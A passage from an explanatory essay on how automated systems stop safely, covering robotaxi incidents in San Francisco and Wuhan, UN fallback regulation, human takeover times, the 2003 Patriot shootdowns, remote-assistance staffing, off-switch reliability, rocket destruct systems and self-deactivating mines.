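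Driving on with damaged equipment is often safer than stopping. Suppose a car that stops in a fast lane has a 1 in 500 chance of being hit before somebody removes it, and the shoulder is 30 seconds away. Driving to the shoulder is safer unless the damaged system would crash more than about once every four hours, and nobody would knowingly put a system that bad on the road.

That calculation spreads the risk of driving evenly over time, so it gives the wrong answer when the danger is in the next few metres, as it was for a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco.

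### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while she was still underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

General Motors commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found several errors that led the car to move. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

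Leaving the lane is normally a good response to a minor collision, because it takes the car away from other traffic. But the software's information about its surroundings is least reliable just after a collision, since the impact may have damaged a sensor or put a person where no sensor points. A safer rule would be to stay still after any contact that the software can't confidently identify, until somebody has looked under the car. Most such contacts would probably be harmless, so the rule would block many lanes for each person it protected. That seems worthwhile on a city street, but much less clearly so on a motorway, where a stopped car can itself cause a fatal crash.

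Cruise first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, Fortune reports. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise hired Exponent and a law firm to review what had happened, but it never recovered and eventually shut down.

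### The San Francisco blackout

Two years later, Waymo had trouble in the same city with cars that waited too long. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

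Sometimes, though, a car would request remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a person at a distance. So many cars did this at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in batches.

A backlog like this can form very suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive four, so almost no car waits. If a blackout raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Halving the requests would bring them back below ten a minute, and the backlog would never form. (How many staff a fleet should have is a separate question.)

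Waymo's main fix was of this kind. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

Fewer checks should mean fewer blocked streets, but each check presumably had some chance of catching a mistake. Reducing them is an improvement if the cars were nearly always right when they asked for one. Waymo's account gives the number of signals crossed but not how often its staff told a car to wait, which would show whether the cars were right that often.

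At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that police officers and other responders were having to move the robotaxis themselves. She called the responders "a default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### The Wuhan stop

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city. Some of the stopped cars were in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026).

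One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, writes that Lu's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis.

Accounts of the cause differ in how much they explain and how much authority they have:

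- The police announced a "system failure" on 1 April and were still investigating.
- Baidu did not respond to reporters at first. An automated message in Lu's car blamed a "network issue".
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central computers more likely than a fault in the driving software.
- A column published in July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered a programmed stop in place. It cites no investigation.

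Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish its findings. By September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

A lost connection is the most plausible explanation. It fits Lu's account, in which the car pulled off the main carriageway after the emergency call system finally responded, so it could evidently still drive. If the cars did lose their connection, they stopped in fast lanes because their designers had chosen that response, and a car whose steering and sensors still worked could have pulled off the main carriageway by itself.

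The emergency call system was also unreliable that night. FintecDaily describes a passenger who reached an employee within seconds, but 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another who pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and had to call customer service more than 20 times. A fault that stops a hundred cars also leads many passengers to call for help at once, perhaps over the same failed network.

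Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and China later stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. China lifted the freeze in July, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in August, mostly on quieter suburban roads. A car that stops in its lane is less dangerous there, but the return doesn't show that the cars would now respond differently to a lost connection.

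A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, requires a car's on-board system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance, according to the July column.

### When the whole fleet stops

Assessing cars one at a time leaves out causes that stop many at once, so it can reasonably lead an engineer to accept stopping in the lane as a last resort. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in its lane once in 1,000 hours of driving and blocks it for half an hour. An average of 0.5 cars would be blocking lanes at any moment. If the stops were independent, the chance of ten or more cars blocking lanes at once would be about one in six billion. In Wuhan, a hundred cars blocked lanes at once because their stops had a shared cause.

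Each stop also does more harm when many cars stop at the same time. Suppose the company has ten recovery crews, and a crew takes half an hour to clear a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, they block lanes for a total of 50 hours. If they all stop at once, the crews clear ten every half hour, the last cars wait five hours, and the total rises to 275 hours. On average, each car then blocks its lane for five and a half times as long, which gives other drivers more time to crash into it. The real total would be higher, because the crews would have to get through the traffic jams.

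Robotaxis can also trap each other, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the San Francisco blackout. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that somebody may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent.

Drones have the same problem. If someone jams the links of ten delivery drones, the lost-link routine sends all ten to the same depot. If they arrive together, each with a minute of power left, and each landing takes 30 seconds, only two will have time to land there.

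Designers can reduce the danger of many vehicles losing communication at once by giving each drone a different alternative site before take-off, or by having cars park themselves when they lose the network. These fallbacks have to work without communication, because losing it triggers them. Testers also need to disconnect many vehicles at once, at least in simulation. A car that stops neatly on a test track whenever it loses its connection would pass a single-car test, but that test would not show what happens when many cars stop together.

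### Should a stop in the road count as a failure?

Smith has campaigned for years for a minimum standard for the mitigated risk condition. In J3016, a level 4 system must reach the condition by itself, whereas a level 3 system can rely on a human driver to take over. In a post for Stanford CIS (2022), Smith argued that this distinction disappears if any stop the system can manage counts as the condition. A car designed so that it can only stop in its lane would then always meet the definition, and every system that could stop would be level 4.

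Smith's solution separates the stop that a system can attain from the stop that people should expect of it. The expected stop depends on the road and on the rest of the vehicle, but not on the automated driving system. It is outside the lanes in use unless the road or the vehicle makes that impossible. Smith gives three examples:

- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car can't reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is all that anyone could expect.
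- A blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. Again, stopping in the lane is acceptable.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the system can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the system has failed, because the car and the road would have allowed something better.

The Wuhan stops failed this test if a lost connection caused them. At least some of Waymo's stops also failed it, though a few cars in gridlocked streets may have had nowhere to go. Smith wrote that a Waymo car is arguably level 3 if it pauses in an active lane while awaiting assistance, in a way that a human driver would not. Level 3 systems rely on a human driver to take over when needed, and these taxis have none.

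Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. A company that had to record every stop in a lane as a failure would also have a reason to make its cars pull over more readily, but the Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed still. The floor would need an exception for collisions, or at least a rule that moving without a clear view of the path is a worse failure than blocking a lane.

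Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to go further than definitions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes him saying that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could take out power, phone networks and some roads together, just when ambulances most need the roads that are still open. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want companies to have to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense because when a whole fleet stops at once, the harm grows faster than the number of cars unless the company also adds recovery crews.

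Waymo's reply covered power cuts, and it offered to work with the mayor's office on emergency plans. This is useful, but it doesn't prove how the fleet would behave in an earthquake. A company can't stage an earthquake, but it could simulate a large fleet losing its network and remote assistance, then publish how many cars left the road without help and how long the rest blocked it. California's DMV said it was talking to robotaxi companies about emergency response and drafting rules for remote drivers.

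### The fallback clauses of UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of automated driving systems in general. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) depositary notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

The regulation distinguishes systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from systems that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if this person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal, interprets the paragraph on leaving the operational design domain as applying to both types of system. Both must "aim" to stop in a safe location that complies with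 traffic rules.

This is weaker than Smith's floor, because a car can aim for the shoulder and still stop in the fast lane. According to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a car must reach the condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the nearest parking spot to stopping in the lane.

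Manufacturers must report any failure by a system to reach the condition. In April 2026 SAE proposed changing the explanation of this duty. SAE's *ADS* (2026) argued that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, since it doesn't define an unsafe place. It also argued that a conflict with other traffic during the stop does not require a report. SAE seems to have been objecting to guidance that asked for more than the rules do, and it had a point about the wording. But under that reading, manufacturers would not have to file this kind of report if a hundred cars came to a stable halt on a ring road, although they might have to report any crashes separately.

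The final text does not appear to have closed this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements between April and June, but no definition of an unsafe stopping place. In July, after the vote, negotiators removed the wording about the chosen stop location from the draft guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). They postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision to the next phase of work.

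The July draft added that a system fails if it doesn't reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer described in the safety case. So a manufacturer whose safety case calls for a stop in the lane could count that stop as a success. The approval authority would have to object to that plan when it reviews the safety case.

In September, Canada proposed requiring a system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, while still listing "stopped in lane" as a possible resting position. Britain suggested considering new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened in San Francisco and probably in Wuhan. The group responsible for the next phase of this work first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals.

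## Can a person stop the system in time?

To prevent harm, a person must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. Drivers asked to take over a car respond in about three seconds on average, but some take several times as long. In 2003, the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery had longer, perhaps a minute, but still shot down a friendly aircraft.

### A human or an automatic stop?

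The best argument for a human stop is that people can recognize problems nobody planned for. Someone watching the pharmacy drone's camera might have seen the helicopter, which neither the drone's rule nor its monitor allowed for. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it couldn't reliably handle ambiguous situations, which it left to its operators. A human stop also makes someone answerable for the decision. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator control over Patriot.

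The argument for an automatic stop is that people are too slow, too few and sometimes unable to reach the system. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* says the Defense Innovation Board's debate centered on whether systems would have to run slowly enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. It quotes Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who believes that "communications and processing speed tilt the equation against human decision making".

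Many systems can take the first action themselves and then wait for a person to decide what to do next, as a car can after braking automatically. The hard cases are those in which the first action can't be undone, such as firing a missile.

### Adding up the seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) breaks a driver's response into stages, from perceiving the alert to pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. The table applies similar stages to a driver and a missile-defence crew. The stage times are only illustrative, but the driver's total matches the average in published studies.

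| Stage | Driver | Missile-defence crew |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the alert and look up: 0.7 s | See a new symbol on the display: 2 s |
| Understand | Find the obstacle and check the next lane: 1.0 s | Check for a friendly signal and radio another unit: 20 s |
| Decide | Brake or steer: 0.5 s | Fire or hold fire: 5 s |
| Act | Press the pedal: 0.5 s | Give the order: 3 s |
| Total needed | 2.7 s | 30 s |
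| Time available | 4.7 s | About 60 s, or under 10 s |

The driver's available time comes from a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The car drives itself at 100 km/h and asks the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. If the brakes slow it at 6 m/s²:

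- distance to the obstacle = 27.8 × 7 = 194 m
- braking distance = 27.8²/(2 × 6) = 64 m
- time left to respond = (194 − 64)/27.8 = 4.7 s

The average driver therefore has two seconds to spare.

Two accounts of the same Patriot engagement disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, reports about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports less than ten seconds. The two accounts may be counting from different moments. The crew could have used a minute to ask another unit whether a friendly aircraft was nearby, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject what the display showed.

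### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all using simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of the range reflects urgency. In one study, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

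People also differ widely in how quickly they take over in the same situation. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour with nothing urgent happening, and the participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, Claims Journal (2017) reported. The two researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

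The advice matters even when the average response time looks safe. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If drivers in the Delft example had the same average and spread, and their times followed a typical skewed (lognormal) curve, about 18% would respond too late to stop, though some of them might still steer around the obstacle.

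Takeovers in real cars can be much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but the drivers were presumably test drivers already watching the road.

A driver can still be in danger after taking over quickly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using assistance systems that they had to supervise. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. But takeover time usually ends at the driver's first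 deliberate input, so it doesn't measure the danger that remains afterward.

Designers can give drivers more warning, and the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. If the request to take over comes very early, however, drivers may not see any danger and may treat it as a false alarm.

### Staying alert when nothing happens

Participants in takeover experiments rarely have time to get bored. In the Delft experiment, each person had nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car began driving itself. Eriksson and Stanton's requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster if they have already had a takeover in the same experiment. Someone supervising a reliable system might wait months for the first takeover request, and would probably respond more slowly than the participants did.

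After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence school asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the Army's study of the question. He concluded that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert while monitoring an automated system. Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and a long run of good results encourages people to stop checking. People who no longer do the job by hand are also slower to detect a problem and take over.

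Hawley draws on earlier research and his own long experience, and gives no figure for how quickly attention declines. But the conclusion fits the Uber crash in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

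On 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, apparently coming straight at them. They checked for a reply from the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio device that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired.

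The British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about. Patriot could also check a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

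If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They could have held fire, but nothing they could see gave them a reason to. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

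Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot's automatic mode couldn't fire until someone had rechecked the target. On 2 April, the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

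Central Command gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre then ordered the launch.

The second look failed in both accounts. In Hawley's account, the order that prepared the launchers also released them to fire. In Central Command's, the extra opinions came from other Patriot units with the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

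Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, but Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command decided against any discipline. Holding a person responsible for stopping a system is fair only if they have a realistic chance to stop it.

Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 missions. But real missiles were so rare that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft.

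After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so the rule largely removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army later tested new software and a command post designed to give crews more complete information, but Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

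People can also be slow to stop other people. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets and hit one. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Even an immediate order might have come too late for the first jet, but the ship had also targeted a third. Janes reported that the Navy partly blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser.

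### How many assistants does a fleet need?

With remote assistance, one person can help many vehicles, but only if few of them need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help every two hours, and each request takes two minutes:

- requests per minute = 1,000/120 = 8.3
- assistants occupied = 8.3 × 2 = 16.7, or about 17

If each vehicle asks every ten minutes instead, the fleet makes 100 requests a minute and occupies 200 assistants.

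These are minimums, because requests don't arrive evenly. An assistant who has nothing to do for a minute can't save that minute for the next rush. For a single assistant handling random requests, the average wait is

wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a request and ρ is the share of time the assistant is busy. With two-minute requests, the wait is 2 minutes at 50% busy, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. As ρ approaches one, there is almost no idle time left in which to clear a backlog.

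Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, because somebody is more likely to be free, but they rise just as sharply near capacity. The table uses the standard formula for such teams (Erlang C) and the lower request rate. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take to handle.

| Assistants | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 5.4 minutes |
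| 18 | 93% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 83% | 12 seconds |
| 25 | 67% | 0.6 seconds |

Increasing the number of assistants from 17 to 20 cuts the average wait by more than 95%. But if requests then rise by a fifth, all 20 are fully occupied and the queue keeps growing, as it did for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

Even a 12-second wait for a remote assistant is too long for a moving car, which travels 160 metres in that time at 30 miles per hour. Assistants can advise a car that has already stopped, but they respond too slowly to stop a moving one in an emergency.

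### Designing for slow or absent people

There is good evidence for alerting drivers when they need to take over. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts with response times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays with times about 15% shorter. An alarm that gives its reason, such as "obstacle ahead, left lane clear" instead of a beep, may also save time, but these results don't show that it does.

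Explanations take time to absorb and can make a mistake more convincing. "Coming straight at you, no IFF reply" would have been an accurate explanation of the Tornado alarm, and it would have encouraged the crew to fire. A better alarm would also list the checks the system had not made, such as "Second IFF code not checked", which might have given the crew a reason to wait.

Designers can also choose what happens if no operator responds. Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode unless an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless somebody stops it. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, holding fire by default would probably have saved the pilot.

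With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, holding fire is the better default, but it is dangerous when a missile is real and could be disastrous in a mass attack. Hawley accepts that crews need automatic operation when many missiles arrive at once. Someone then has to notice that the situation has changed and switch modes, which again depends on an alert operator.

Companies or regulators can limit how many vehicles each person supervises. In the staffing example, 20 assistants supervise 1,000 vehicles, or 50 each. That works if each vehicle asks for help every two hours. If each asks every ten minutes, even five vehicles per assistant would leave no spare capacity. A fixed ratio could therefore be far too loose in a storm and needlessly strict on a quiet day. A limit on waiting times, tested with a sudden rise in requests, would address the danger more directly.

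A very strict ratio also makes boredom worse. With one supervisor per car, each would have two minutes of work every two hours.

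## How reliable is the off switch itself?

Even if a person or a monitor triggers a stop in time, the equipment that carries it out may not work. A relay can stick or a battery can go flat, even when nobody has forged or blocked the command. The same equipment can also stop a system that is working properly.

### Failing to act, and acting for no reason

Suppose the pharmacy's drone has a cut-off that stops the motors and opens a parachute. If the cut-off jams, the drone keeps flying when it should come down. If a loose connector triggers it, the drone comes down on whatever is below, which might be a road.

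An off switch can fail to stop a machine when it should, or stop it when it shouldn't, and reducing one of these errors often increases the other. Engineers can design the switch so that the machine runs only while current flows through the switch's circuit. A broken wire then stops the machine instead of disabling the switch. This suits a warehouse robot, but on a drone whose off switch opens a parachute, any broken wire in that circuit would open the parachute.

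Adding a second cut-off involves the same tradeoff. As with a pair of monitors, letting either one act makes missed stops rarer and false stops more common, while requiring both to agree does the reverse. PTQ (2024), a journal for refinery engineers, illustrates this with a channel (one complete set of shut-off equipment) that fails 1% of the time when needed:

| Arrangement | Fails when needed | False stops |
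|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | One in 100 years |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.013% | One in 50 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2% | One in 10,000 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.04% | One in about 3,000 years |

Three channels do better than one on both counts, so voting among three is attractive despite the cost. But these figures assume that the channels fail independently. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group, lists formulas from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, that include a term for failures with a shared cause. If 5% of a channel's hidden failures also disable the others, a pair of channels, either of which can stop the machine, fails 0.06% of the time instead of 0.013%. Most of that 0.06% comes from shared causes, so more channels of the same kind would hardly help.

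### Failures that nobody notices

A cut-off that is rarely used can be broken for months before anyone finds out. IEC 61508 therefore uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment doesn't work when something calls on it. Suppose hidden failures happen at a constant rate λ, and technicians test the cut-off every T hours and repair it immediately:

- chance of a hidden failure between two tests ≈ λT
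- average share of the interval for which it stays hidden = ½
- probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If an off switch develops one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.0044, or about one demand in 230. Testing it every month would reduce that to about one in 2,700.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the formula to equipment needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. For equipment in constant use, such as a taxi's brakes, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

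The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose the drone's yearly test checks that the cut-off stops the motors but not that the parachute opens, and so misses a fifth of the hidden failures. If those failures go undetected until the drone is retired after five years, the average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to 0.0079.

Testing can introduce faults too. If a technician forgets to reconnect the cut-off after one test in 1,000, that adds 0.001 to the probability of failure, however often the tests take place. With monthly tests, this mistake would add more to that probability than worn-out parts would.

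### Destroying a rocket

Rockets carry explosive charges that break them up if they veer towards people, but nobody can test a charge and then use it. A safety officer on the ground or an autonomous flight safety system on board can send the command to detonate them.

US launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required these systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, a figure that US military test ranges still use. Showing this through testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure, or 4,742 with one. A fully realistic trial also destroys a rocket, so the rules instead required an analysis that combined the reliability of every component and allowed for the effects of storage, transport, handling and flight.

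Redundancy greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a rocket has two identical destruct systems, either of which can break it up. If they fail independently, each can fail as often as one time in 32, because 1/32 × 1/32 is about 1/1,000. Showing that takes only 94 trials without a failure. But if 5% of the failures affect both systems at once, the pair could fail about one time in 400, more than twice as often as the requirement allows. Engineers can't detect this by testing a single system 94 times, so they have to look for shared causes in the design, such as a common battery.

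Component tests help mainly because engineers can run them under harsher conditions than a flight and infer reliability in flight from the margin. If one destruct system has ten parts that must all work, each part needs a reliability of about 0.9999 for the system to reach 0.999, and demonstrating that by counting successes would take some 30,000 trials per part. The 2025 standard of the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges, has chapters on qualifying components, testing the system before launch and finding single points of failure. A reliability of 0.999 is thus a prediction from a model, and nobody has observed it directly.

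An accidental explosion is also dangerous, particularly near the launch pad. The launch rules therefore required that no single fault could disable the system in flight or set it off in a way that endangered the public.

Newer US rules recognize two classes of flight safety system, "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability". Under draft guidance in the Federal Register (2025) for the reduced reliability class, launch companies should still specify tests for each component, much as the military ranges do.

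### Starship's late break-up

The first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, shows what a component-by-component analysis can miss. The rocket left its expected path, lost altitude and began to tumble, and its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. According to SpaceX's statement, which Tesla Oracle reposted, the command "fired all detonators as expected". But the rocket broke up only after what the FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, called "an unexpected delay" in its letter closing the investigation.

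Fortune (2023) reported that the system took nearly a minute, which SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said was much longer than expected, while the space-industry outlet Payload put the delay at 40 seconds. Even in 40 seconds, a rocket moving sideways at 300 metres per second would travel 12 kilometres, which could take it well outside the cleared area.

The sensors, software and detonators all worked, but the explosion didn't destroy the rocket quickly enough. A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would have recorded a success. The parts met their specification, so the off switch passed verification, but it failed validation because the rocket kept flying.

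The FAA's letter lists 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX tested an upgraded version on a booster, Payload reported, and fitted larger charges before the second flight in November 2023. OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports that mission control lost contact with the upper stage late in that flight and that SpaceX said the automatic system had triggered. This was encouraging, but at 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. The larger charges and the test on a booster are much better reasons to trust the new system.

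### Mines that must switch themselves off

A landmine explodes without anyone approving it, and usually nobody is there to turn it off when the fighting ends. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international treaty on mines and booby traps, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that armed forces scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
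- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to self-destruct, but only ten may still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself late, the backup has to disable 990 of them. Writing b for the backup's failure probability, and assuming that it fails independently of the self-destruct mechanism:

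- 0.1 × b ≤ 0.001
- b ≤ 0.01

The backup may fail no more than one time in 100. If the two mechanisms are independent, manufacturers can test each one separately. Supporting the 10% limit on self-destruct failures takes 29 trials without a failure, and supporting the 1% limit on backup failures takes 299, compared with 2,995 for the combined limit of 0.1%. However, two separate claims at 95% confidence guarantee only about 90% confidence in the combination. But if even 2% of self-destruct failures have a cause that also disables the backup, two mines in 1,000 will still work, which is twice the limit.

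Under the protocol, a mine self-deactivates when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. This helps make the backup independent, because nothing has to move or explode and a jammed part or failed detonator doesn't prevent it. However, the mine still contains explosive, and somebody has to remove it.

The protocol limits only the share of mines that fail to destroy or deactivate themselves on time, not the share that explode too early. Its rules are also weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an effective self-destruct or neutralizing mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", with no required percentages.

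The 1991 Gulf War, which predates the protocol, gives some reason to doubt figures from manufacturers and armies. According to GAO, US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, notes that the reported failure rate of 0.01% would have left about 12 unexploded mines, but a clearance contractor reported 1,977 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

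The Department of Defense replied that the contractor's records were unreliable. They included 746 failed mines of a type that US forces had fired only 432 times. The records are therefore a poor basis for calculating a precise failure rate. But even without those 746, they list 1,231 failed mines, about 100 times the number expected for the whole war. For the official rate to be right, the contractor would have had to misidentify about 99% of them.

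### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The best evidence on how a self-destruct device performs in war comes from the M85, a small bomb, or bomblet, made by Israel Military Industries (IMI). An artillery shell releases 49 of them above a target. The M85 isn't an autonomous system, but researchers have compared thousands of test firings with counts of unexploded bomblets, or duds, on a battlefield.

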